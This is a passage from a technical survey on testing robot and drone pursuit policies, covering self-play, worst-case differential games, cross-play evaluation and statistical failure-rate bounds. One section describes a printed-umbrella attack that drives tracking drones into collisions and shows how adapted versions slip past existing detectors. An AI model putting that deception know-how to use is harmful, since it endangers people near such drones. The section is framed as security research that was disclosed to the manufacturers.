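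## Testing against opponents that adapt or deceive

A pursuer's success rate can change completely when its opponent changes. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* measures this effect in simulation. The researchers trained a drone carrying a net against an evader that was learning at the same time. Both policies received exact positions and velocities instead of camera images. The researchers ran 10,000 chases for each combination of three pursuers and three evaders, in an arena 40 metres long and wide. The table gives the share of chases that ended in capture within ten seconds.

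| Pursuer | Hovering drone | Drone fleeing by a simple rule | Trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight at the target | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Follows a guidance rule for agile targets | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The trained pursuer is the best of the three against the evader it trained against and by far the worst against a target that does not move. It ran out of time in 74 per cent of its chases after the hovering drone. The researchers think it probably never encountered a stationary target in training. They add that it cannot detect that the target is stationary because it has no memory. This second explanation is only partly convincing, because the policy's inputs include its own velocity and the relative velocity, which together show that the target is not moving now. However, the policy has no record that the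 target has been still for several seconds.

The evasion rate also depends on what counts as an evasion. The trained evader scored an evasion in 74.6 per cent of chases against the pursuer that steers straight at it, but in nearly all of those evasions the pursuer had crashed or left the arena. That pursuer's steering rule ignores walls, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the evader dodges.

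A count of successful trials is even harder to interpret when the opponent is human. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes an interceptor drone that stays between a protected area and an approaching drone flown by a person. Its developers chose not to rely on this count because the outcome depended on how the pilot flew and on safety interventions at close range.

### The worst possible opponent

One way to avoid choosing an opponent is to assume the worst one. The mathematics for this is the theory of *differential games*, which Rufus Isaacs founded in the 1950s. As Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, explain, both sides share one quantity, usually the time until capture. The pursuer tries to make it small and the evader tries to make it large. The *value* of a state $s$ is the capture time when both play as well as possible:

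$$V(s) = \min_{\pi^{\text{p}}}\ \max_{\pi^{\text{e}}}\ T(s, \pi^{\text{p}}, \pi^{\text{e}}),$$

where $T$ is the capture time that results from the pursuer's strategy $\pi^{\text{p}}$ and the evader's strategy $\pi^{\text{e}}$. A pursuer that plays its optimal strategy will need at most $V(s)$ whatever the evader does, so the guarantee requires no prediction of the evader's behaviour.

Take the speeds from the simulator of Bajcsy and colleagues, 3 metres per second for the pursuer and 2.5 for the evader. Put both on an endless open plane, let each see the other perfectly and turn instantly, and start them 6 metres apart. If the pursuer always runs straight at the evader, the gap shrinks by at least 0.5 metres every second. The evader can hold it to exactly that by running directly away. With capture at 0.89 metres,

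$$V = \frac{6 - 0.89}{3 - 2.5} \approx 10.2 \text{ seconds}.$$

The evader can make the chase last that long if it keeps running away, however well the pursuer moves, but it cannot extend the chase further by dodging. The pursuer covers about 31 metres.

In less simple games the value has no such formula, but it still obeys a local rule. If $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes under the two commands $u^{\text{p}}$ and $u^{\text{e}}$, then before capture

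$$\min_{u^{\text{p}}}\ \max_{u^{\text{e}}}\ \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s, u^{\text{p}}, u^{\text{e}}) = -1.$$

When both sides play optimally, the remaining time falls by one second per second. This condition is a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which a computer can solve on a grid of states if the state consists of only a few numbers. Bajcsy and colleagues could solve their version because the state of their chase has only three numbers, two for relative position and one for relative heading. Tang and colleagues point out that the method scales poorly to drones that move and rotate in three dimensions.

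Turning limits alone can greatly affect whether and when a pursuer catches an evader. The simulated Berkeley robot can turn at no more than 2 radians per second. If the evader starts directly behind it and runs away, the robot needs 1.6 seconds to turn round on the spot, and the gap grows to 9.9 metres. Capture then comes after about 19.6 seconds, and the Berkeley simulations stop at 20. Because the robot is only half a metre per second faster than the evader, each second it spends standing still adds five seconds of running. In Isaacs's best-known example, the "homicidal chauffeur", a fast car with a limited turning circle chases a slower pedestrian who can change direction instantly. Whether the driver can guarantee capture depends on the speeds, the turning radius and the capture distance.

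### When the evader can leave the picture

The 10.2-second guarantee assumes that the pursuer can always aim at the evader. A pursuer with a camera cannot do this when the evader is out of view, so the calculation then gives no limit on how long the search will take.

Ruiz (2026), in *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer*, works out when an evader can force its way out of view. The pursuer moves like a car, with a smallest turning radius $r$, and its camera covers a cone that extends an angle $\alpha$ to either side of straight ahead. The evader can move in any direction, at $\nu$ times the pursuer's top speed. Suppose the evader has reached the edge of the cone at distance $\rho$. It moves outward across that edge at a speed of up to

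$$v_{\text{e}} + v\sin\alpha - \omega\rho,$$

where $v_{\text{e}}$ is the evader's speed, $v$ is the pursuer's forward speed and $\omega$ is the rate at which the pursuer turns towards the evader. Turning helps less at short range. Driving forward makes matters worse, for the same reason that a road sign slides out of a driver's view as the car passes it. Reversing makes $v$ negative and helps.

If the pursuer can only drive forward, an evader at the edge of the camera's view can therefore escape it from any distance below $r(\nu + \sin\alpha)$. Ruiz takes this result from work by Lewin and Olsder in 1979. If the pursuer can also reverse, the distance falls to $r(\nu - \sin\alpha)$. For a car with the Berkeley speeds and turning limit and a 60-degree camera, these distances are 2.0 and 0.5 metres. The Berkeley robot cannot reverse in its simulator, but it can stop and turn on the spot, so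 $v$ is zero and the same expression gives 1.25 metres. Its capture distance is 0.89 metres, so an agile person who reaches the edge of the view between 0.89 and 1.25 metres away can leave it whatever the robot does.

The Berkeley reward encourages the robot to close in, and so brings it to where it can most easily lose its target. A robot that only has to keep someone in view would do better to stay farther away.

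Ruiz also proves when the pursuer can keep the evader in view forever. If $\nu \le \sin\alpha$, a pursuer that reverses in a straight line never loses the evader. At the Berkeley speeds, this would require a camera covering at least 113 degrees. With a narrower view, an evader that is no faster than the pursuer can escape only from a small dart-shaped region just in front of the pursuer, and a faster evader can escape from anywhere. The proof assumes flat ground without obstacles, a camera with unlimited range, and a pursuer that knows exactly where the evader is until it leaves the cone. The game ends when the evader leaves the cone, so the theorem does not cover finding it again.

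An evader can also escape by getting behind an obstacle, and *Usable boundary for visibility-based surveillance-evasion games* (2023) analyses evaders that try to do this as quickly as possible. Searching a building or a street plan in a way that is guaranteed to find the evader usually takes several robots. In *ViPER* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a team of pursuers learns to search a map so that even an evader that knows everything and moves arbitrarily fast cannot get past them.

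The worst-case guarantees are exact, but they apply to players with more information than a camera provides. This is also why the optimal strategy worked poorly for teaching the Berkeley robot.

### Opponents that learn

When researchers cannot compute the worst-case opponent, they train an opponent instead. In self-play, both sides learn, so each must adapt as the other improves. But a policy can learn to beat its current opponent without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always adapts to the other's latest choice keeps cycling through the same moves. Pursuit policies can do this too, which researchers call *strategy cycling*. They can also lose the ability to beat opponents they no longer meet, which is called *forgetting*.

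The training curves in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* show several such swings. The pursuer learned to catch a predictable evader, the evader learned to fly well and the catches stopped, and then the pursuer found a new method. Both curves eventually levelled off, and the researchers suggest that the two policies were approaching a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This is hard to reconcile with the hovering drone, which did nothing yet escaped far more often than the trained evader. If the two sides' interests were exactly opposed, no evader could do better against an equilibrium pursuer than the equilibrium evader does. The rewards are not exactly opposed, since both sides also lose points for crashing, but flat training curves are still weak evidence that a pursuer can handle any opponent.

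The usual remedy is to store earlier versions of the opponent and keep training against them. *Fictitious self-play* draws these frozen opponents at random with equal probability. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play draws the difficult ones more often. If the current policy fails against stored opponent $j$ in a share $f_j$ of its attempts, the chance of drawing that opponent is

$$p_j = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{f_j^{\,\beta}}{\sum_k f_k^{\,\beta}},$$

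where $N$ is the number of stored opponents, $\epsilon$ is the share of the draws that ignores difficulty, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the rest favours hard opponents. Tang and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. With three stored opponents and failure rates of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the hardest then supplies 57 per cent of the training and the easiest 12.

### Further training and a worse pursuer

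In AgilePE, the two-drone system of Tang and colleagues, each policy receives its own drone's position, orientation and velocity, and the last ten relative positions and orientations of the other drone. A fixed placeholder replaces the relative data when the other drone is outside the simulated field of view. Neither policy uses camera images. The main measure is the *in-view rate*, the share of time the evader spends inside the pursuer's 60-degree cone and within 3 metres.

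The researchers first trained pursuer and evader policies by plain self-play, with the newest pursuer always facing the newest evader. They saved both policies at intervals and later ran 128 simulated chases for each pairing of a saved pursuer with a saved evader. This separates a pursuer's progress from its opponent's.

| Pursuer and evader | In-view rate, first run | In-view rate, second run |
|---|---|---|
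| Pursuer after 10,000 updates, evader after 10,000 | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| Pursuer after 20,000 updates, same evader | 0.551 | 0.456 |
| Final pursuer, about 30,000 updates, same evader | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| Final pursuer, final evader | 0.909 | 0.793 |

The pursuer adapted to its latest opponent and partly forgot an earlier one. In the jointly trained pairs, the in-view rate rose from 0.160 at the start of self-play to 0.909, but the pursuer became much worse against the evader saved at 10,000 updates. Testing only the jointly trained pairs would have made the pursuer look excellent.

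The evader had also become easier to follow, at least for a simple scripted pursuer. This pursuer kept the initial evader in view 9.5 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 4 per cent after 2,000 updates, then rose to 12.3 per cent for the final version. The scripted pursuer is a weak test because it flies at no more than half a metre per second, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it hardly distinguishes one evader from another. But it is useful for noticing drift because it never changes.

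They then compared plain self-play with the two methods that use stored opponents, giving each role the same amount of training. Averaged over all three groups of learned opponents, plain self-play produced the best pursuers and the best evaders. Against evaders from fictitious self-play, though, the prioritised pursuers did better than the plain self-play pursuers, with an in-view rate of 0.773 compared with 0.682. Each method had only two training runs, and the runs could differ greatly, so the ranking could easily change with more runs. For example, a rule that steers at the target averaged 0.376 against the two evaders from fictitious self-play, but the spread implies about 0.19 against one and 0.57 against the other, even though both were trained the same way.

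For the physical test, Tang and colleagues tried several learned policies in preliminary flights, then chose one pair trained with plain self-play. The pair flew ten times in an arena 6 metres square and 2 metres high, starting 1 to 4 metres apart. Motion capture supplied positions 200 times a second, and each drone ran its policy onboard 60 times a second. None of the flights ended in a crash, but ten flights are too few to rule out a crash rate of one in four. The average in-view rate was 0.641, nearly the same as in simulation. Near-maximum speed averaged 2.0 metres per second for the pursuer and 3.5 for the evader, both somewhat lower than in simulation.

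The flights also reproduced a tactic from the simulations. The evader dashed towards a wall, reversed and moved behind the pursuer, exploiting the time the pursuer needs to turn. In other episodes it swung from side to side across the edge of the cone. So the simulator predicted both the average result and some of the manoeuvres of this pair. Neither drone flew against any other opponent, and the results with saved evaders give little reason to expect 0.641 to hold against a different opponent.

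### Cross-play as a test procedure

Pairing policies that did not train together can also serve as a systematic test, called *cross-play*. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained pursuers and evaders in 13 generations. In their population-based methods, each new policy trained against frozen opponents from all previous generations and some rule-based opponents. For comparison, they trained other policies only against the latest opponent. They then had every generation of pursuer chase every generation of evader and put the win rates in a table, with a row for each pursuer and a column for each evader.

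Each row of the table shows how one pursuer performs against old, current and future opponents. If later pursuers still beat early evaders, high win rates fill one half of the table. This triangular pattern appeared clearly with prioritised population training and only weakly with latest-opponent training. A pursuer that beats the evader of its own generation but loses to one from five generations earlier has lost some of what it learned earlier. A single average over the whole table would hide this loss, as would a list of results against contemporaries.

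The researchers also tested each method's final policies against those of the other two methods. They scored each method by its win rate as pursuer or as evader, whichever was lower, so that strength in one role could not make up for weakness in the other. They repeated this test from 60 different starting arrangements near the middle of the arena, and the table includes those results.

| Training opponents | Score from the standard start | Score from 60 varied starts |
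|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| All stored opponents equally | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Difficult stored opponents more often | 0.59 | 0.44 |

In the standard test, each pairing had 1,024 chases per training run, but every drone started within 10 centimetres of the same point, so the results are weak evidence about other starting positions. When the positions varied, all three scores fell but the methods ranked in the same order. That ranking differs from the one in AgilePE, where training against the latest opponent did best on average. However, one task rewards capture and the other rewards keeping the evader in view, and neither study has more than three training runs per method in its main comparison, so it remains unclear which training method is better in general.

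Cross-play also showed that the best method's pursuers caught hovering drones less often than pursuers trained with equal sampling. The sampler had kept a single difficulty score for hovering, circling and figure-eight targets, so success against the moving targets reduced practice against the hovering one. When the researchers gave hovering its own score in three extra runs, the pursuers caught hovering drones again. Matches between learned opponents would not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason to include very easy targets in the table.

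Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then flew 42 chases with two real drones of about 40 grams each and tracked their positions with motion capture. The prioritised pursuer caught an evader trained by the same method in all five flights. Against the evader trained with equal sampling, it made two captures in five flights and left the arena in two of the others. Five flights per pairing are too few to compare opponents reliably. Human pilots flew some of the opposing drones, but they used a slower type of command, so the researchers treat those flights only as a check that the policies react sensibly.

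To apply the procedure to a new pursuer, a tester would freeze it, collect evaders from several training runs and methods, add simple scripted ones, and run the pursuer against each evader from the same wide set of starting positions. The pursuer's lowest result is then more informative than its average, though an evader the tester didn't include could still produce a lower one.

### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

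A tester can go beyond a fixed collection of opponents by freezing the pursuer and training a new evader to beat it. The idea goes back to 1953, when Lloyd Shapley analysed games played over many steps. Michael Littman proposed these games as a framework for reinforcement learning in 1994. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains alongside an adversary trained to make it fail. Bajcsy and colleagues describe the learned evader in their study as one round of that method.

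Their evader earned points for its distance from the pursuer and lost 80 when caught. At first it learned little because the pursuer, whose policy was frozen, caught it too easily, so the researchers slowed the pursuer down and then raised its speed in steps. Without this adjustment, a tester may conclude that the pursuer has no weaknesses when the evader has failed to learn.

Even a well-trained evader can miss better strategies. When the pursuers had perfect knowledge of the evader's position, they caught the learned evader about as quickly as one that moved at random, while an evader that followed the computed optimal strategy did much better. The comparison is imperfect because each pursuer had trained against the evader it faced, but it suggests that the learned evader was far from the hardest possible opponent. An adversary that finds a way to win gives the tester a concrete failure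 to reproduce, but an adversary may also find none because it is weak.

### Deceiving the camera

The opponents discussed so far could only move, but an opponent of a camera-based robot can also change what the camera records. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a person being followed by a drone carried a specially printed umbrella. It made the drone's tracker misjudge the situation, and the drone came closer than it should have. These drones use a neural network to locate the person in the image and an ordinary control rule to keep the distance, with no reinforcement learning. But a learned pursuit policy that gets its target's position from such a network, as the Berkeley robot's does, would act on the same false information.

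Xie and colleagues tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without knowing how the drones' software worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never hit anyone. A DJI Neo and a HoverAir, which normally follow at about 2 metres, had more collisions. The Neo collided in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. The researchers suspect that the Mini has checks on its tracking that the lighter models lack. Only one of their printed umbrellas worked on these products. They reported the problem to the manufacturers before publication.

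They also report success rates of up to 100 per cent on trackers whose workings they knew. Those figures need more caution. For safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it, and stopped where the tracker's output matched its starting value. The starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials met the 9-metre criterion before they began. Only two of the six umbrellas met the more demanding standard of bringing the drone to within half a metre, and they did so in every trial.

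The drone keeps its target in view during this failure, so an in-view rate would stay high even as the drone flew towards a collision. This is another reason for testers to measure the true distance independently of the robot.

Xie and colleagues tested three existing detectors that look for inconsistencies in a vision system's output. They tested two of them, PercepGuard and VOGUES, against a basic version of the deception and a version adapted to the detector.

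| Detector | Alarms in normal tracking | Alarms with an ordinary umbrella | Basic deception | Adapted deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard, which checks whether the tracked outline behaves like a pedestrian, caught most of the basic attempts and almost none of the adapted ones. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and with the person's posture. It raised an alarm in about half of the adapted cases but did so more often for a plain umbrella, so an operator who set it to ignore umbrellas would probably miss the deception too. VisionGuard checks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. In a drone simulator, it missed the deception at every alarm threshold the researchers tried, even at thresholds where normal following triggered it. The test used only one deceptive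 sequence of about 130 frames.

The comparison is somewhat hard on the defences because their designers built them for other tasks, such as driving and tracking several objects at once, and Xie and colleagues had to rebuild an unreleased part of VOGUES. But an opponent who can buy the same drone can also study its defences, so the adapted version is the fairer test of security. A detection rate measured against an opponent who does not know about the detector can overstate how well it would work against one who does, just as a catch rate measured against a hovering evader can overstate performance against one that tries to escape.

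Other defences change the tracker. Some methods can prove that small image changes will not alter a network's classification, and others train the network on deceptive examples. Xie and colleagues know of no version of either for networks that follow a single object. One defence designed for such trackers cleans each image before the network uses it, but it addresses small changes to individual pixels, and its repeated calculations are too slow for a drone in flight. A tracker that processes fewer images per second is also more likely to lose its target.

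## Estimating a failure rate from trials

Ten flights without a crash are weaker evidence than they seem. If a robot fails in a share $p$ of its trials and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

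Tang and colleagues made ten clean flights with their two drones, which puts an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes almost 3,000.

If the robot failed $k$ times, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

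This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to reinforcement-learning policies that a tester can run but not inspect.

| Trials | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure | Bound with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a policy's failure rate is at most 1 per cent. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to 473. The fixed-wing drone of van Hamersveld and colleagues succeeded in three of six attempts to follow a real aircraft, so its failure rate could be as high as 85 per cent or as low as 15 per cent, with each bound calculated separately at 95 per cent confidence.

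Published intervals vary with the method. The earlier bounds are one-sided, giving only an upper limit on the failure rate, while a two-sided interval divides the 5 per cent chance of error between its two ends. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2 per cent on the success rate. The one-sided limit is 86.1 per cent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses an approximation called the Wilson interval, which runs from 49 to 94 per cent for eight successes in ten trials.

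### How a chase breaks the assumptions

The bound holds only if the test conditions are drawn from the same distribution as the conditions in use, the policy stays the same, the trials are independent, and nobody used these results to choose the policy. All four requirements are hard to meet in pursuit tasks.

The opponent is the most important condition in a chase. The simulated interceptor that did far worse against a hovering drone than against its training opponent flew 10,000 chases against each, enough to estimate each rate to within about one percentage point. More chases against the training opponent would have made that estimate more precise without showing how the interceptor does against a hovering drone. If a tester draws evaders at random from a defined population, such as visitors to a particular park, the bound applies to chases with that population. It doesn't cover someone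 who has watched the robot, learned that hiding works, and hides every time.

Policies also change between trials, and any retraining resets the trial count to zero. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate or the number of past observations a policy receives alters the system under test.

Independence is easiest to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode and resets the simulator so that nothing carries over. A real robot carries over its battery charge and any slight damage, and *Physical AI* adds shared setups and operators as sources of correlation. If each lap were independent, the 75 crash-free laps flown by Verraest and colleagues' drone would give an upper bound on the crash rate of 3.9 per cent per lap. If the conditions of a flight largely decide what happens on all of its laps, it is better to count the 15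 flights, which gives a bound of 18 per cent per flight. Trials with human evaders are also dependent, because a person whom the robot has caught twice will probably try something different the third time.

Choosing the best policy after the tests can also make the bound too low. Suppose a team flies ten policies ten times each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 30 per cent. There is a 25 per cent chance that at least one policy completes all ten flights, and the team would then report an upper bound of 26 per cent for it. The simplest remedy is to fly the chosen policy again and count only the new flights. The team could also divide the permitted 5 per cent error among the ten policies, but this raises the bound for ten flights without a failure to 41 per cent. The race drone of Bahnam and colleagues completed 38 of 43 flights, which gives an upper bound of 23 per cent on its failure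 rate. This bound is somewhat optimistic because the drone's network was the most reliable of several.

### Guarantees that account for training

The training algorithm tries very many policies and keeps one that did well in the training environments, so a good score there may partly be luck. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") add a penalty to account for this luck. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied them to robots that act on rich sensor data.

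An environment in their method is everything external to the robot, such as an arrangement of obstacles. The designer has $N$ training environments, drawn independently from a source $\mathcal{D}$ that nobody needs to describe. Before seeing them, the designer fixes a *prior* $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies. Training produces a second distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy from that. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments,

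$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments from the same source. $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the training environments. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. The penalty grows with this divergence because a distribution that moved further may have fitted more of the peculiarities of the training environments.

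Suppose a policy distribution collides in 5 per cent of 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The formula then gives an upper bound of 14.7 per cent on the expected collision rate in new environments. A tighter form of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported results, gives 10.4 per cent. With only 100 environments, the formula above would give 35 per cent.

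The method was tested on a small drone, the Parrot Swing. The drone's policy distribution was chosen by minimising the bound over 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, not by reinforcement learning. This guaranteed that the drone would avoid collisions in at least 88.6 per cent of new environments on average. In 20 real flights it succeeded 18 times, or 90 per cent. That result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it well, because two failures in 20 are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent. The drone also received simulated depth readings, so the flights did not test a real camera.

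*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) gives such guarantees for deep networks that steered a simulated drone with a vision sensor and a simulated four-legged robot. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, by Hsu, Ren and colleagues, covers a case closer to a learned pursuit robot: a policy trained by reinforcement learning to navigate indoors from colour images, without depth measurements or a map. A first round of training in simulation produced the prior, and a second round, in a more specific set of rooms, produced the final distribution and its guarantee. A run that enters the failure set earns no reward, so the guarantee covers safety as well as reaching the target. Hsu's page on the paper gives lower bounds of 70 to 90 per cent on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. The researchers also ran the policy on a real four-legged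 robot.

These bounds still allow failure in 10 to 30 per cent of cases, which is far too much for a robot that moves among people. According to Hsu and colleagues, the method also needs at least a few hundred environments to give a reasonably tight bound. Their second round used simulated environments too, so the guarantee covers real rooms only if they come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Because the bound applies to the average over environments, a robot could meet it while failing every time in one kind of room.

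For pursuit, each environment would have to include an evader, so the designer would need several hundred evaders drawn independently from one population. An evader who adapts to the finished robot falls outside that population. Majumdar and colleagues extend the theorem to a changed source, provided someone can state a limit on how much it has changed, but nobody can do this for an unknown opponent. Applied directly, their inequality for the changed source also can't give a collision bound below 37 per cent, even for a policy that never collides in the original environments.

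### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but may all be wrong in the same direction. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running a small number of trials twice, once on the robot and once in a matching simulated scene. If $Y_i$ is the real score of trial $i$, $f_i$ its simulated score, $n$ the number of pairs and $N$ the number of additional simulations, one version of their estimate is

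$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

Say a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 51 times in simulation but only 45 times in reality. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points on those pairs, so the corrected estimate is 80 per cent. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Its confidence interval remains valid however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes the interval wider.

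Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm with two cameras and policies trained by imitation. The first policy had learned only to pick up a tomato, and they tested it on other objects. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 additional simulations, the average width of the 90 per cent interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure, getting an interval that narrow from real tests alone would have taken over 25 per cent more hardware effort. Each real score was the average of five runs with one object, so the 60 evaluations took 300 runs of the arm.

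The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. In the tomato experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second, more general policy, it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20 per cent. Leaving out a difficult starting position reduced the correlation to about −0.05 and eliminated the saving. The method helps only when the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

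Extra simulations help much less with rare failures. Suppose the real and simulated results agree in all 60 pairs and the simulated robot never fails. The robot could still fail in reality but succeed in simulation in up to 4.9 per cent of trials. A million more simulations would not lower that bound, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300 pairs unless the tester made further assumptions about the simulator.

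Pairing trials is also difficult in a chase, because a tester can put a mug back in the same place but can't make a person dodge the same way twice. Replaying the person's recorded path in the simulator does not solve this, because the recorded person no longer reacts to the pursuer. Tang and colleagues' simulator matched the average result of ten flights, but that is not evidence that it could predict any single flight.

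### Comparing policies and stopping early

Small tests often cannot show which of two policies is better. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, yet the estimated probability that the second policy was better was still 11 per cent. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy at conventional error rates.

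Testers will want to add trials when a result is unclear and stop once it is clear. If the test was designed for a fixed number of trials, checking repeatedly makes a false result more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a *sequential* test designed for repeated checking. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a permitted error rate in advance. A computer then works out, for every possible running score, whether to declare a winner or continue.

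The researchers applied STEP to camera-based robot arms. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials, and STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. In another comparison, a policy put a carrot on a plate in 68 per cent of 100 trials, and in 59 per cent when distracting objects were more common, and STEP reached no decision. The researchers estimate that if those were the true success rates, the test would need a maximum of about 500 trials per condition.

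A newer test can use partial credit as well as success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials they update it to

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big),$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, is a stake set before the results are known. The test declares the new policy better if $X$ reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, eight trials in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 26. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester looks.

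On recorded tests of robot arms, partial credit reduced hardware runs by about 45 per cent compared with a fixed plan of 500. Sequential tests that used only success and failure reduced them by 16 to 25 per cent. In most comparisons of reinforcement-learning policies for simulated bodies without cameras, fewer than 100 trials per policy were enough.

A pursuit test could use capture time or closest distance as its graded score, but the average score should not replace collision counts. A pursuer that usually keeps its distance could have a better average closest distance and still hit more people. A comparison can show that one policy is better without showing that either is good enough, so *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) argues for bounds on each policy's own performance. All of these tests assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, so they don't apply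 when the evader learns during the test.

### Testing inside a world model

A world model can replace a hand-built simulator. The policy chooses an action from a generated camera image, and the world model generates the image that should follow. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) used a vision-language model to judge whether the robot in the generated video had succeeded. The generated trials ranked the policies correctly, although the world model still had trouble generating realistic contact between the robot and objects.

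Some later papers report high correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real runs of each policy with 50 generated ones and found a correlation of 0.88 between the success rates. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision from the physical state raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89, with large gains on some tasks and almost none on another. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions.

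That last figure measures only whether the model can predict the result of known actions. The model received each session's first image and sequence of actions, then generated the outcome. The policy did not respond to the generated images, so a mistake in one image could not change its next action. Predicting a failure rate before a robot's first run also requires predicting the actions, and errors can compound because each action affects the next image and each image affects the next action.

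High correlation can also hide a constant bias. If a model adds ten percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is wrong. The known errors tend to overstate success. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real runs per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models sometimes showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. On the trend line for those models, a policy that never succeeded would still score about 9 per cent. Improved training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. An error of 7 points still allows a poor policy to be distinguished from a good one, but it is far too large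 to distinguish a 1 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one.

Even a world model's ranking of policies can depend on how many sampling steps it uses to generate images, a setting that affects its speed. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when they used only two steps, while others kept the right order. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes judging a world model by its agreement with real outcomes, including the risks it predicts, instead of by how realistic its videos look.

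World models are useful for deciding which policies to try on a robot first. To support a claim about the failure rate, their results need to be corrected with paired real trials, as any other simulator's do. Badithela and colleagues suggest this correction as future work. The studies above all concern robots that handle objects, so how well a world model would predict an evader remains untested.

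### What a test report must contain

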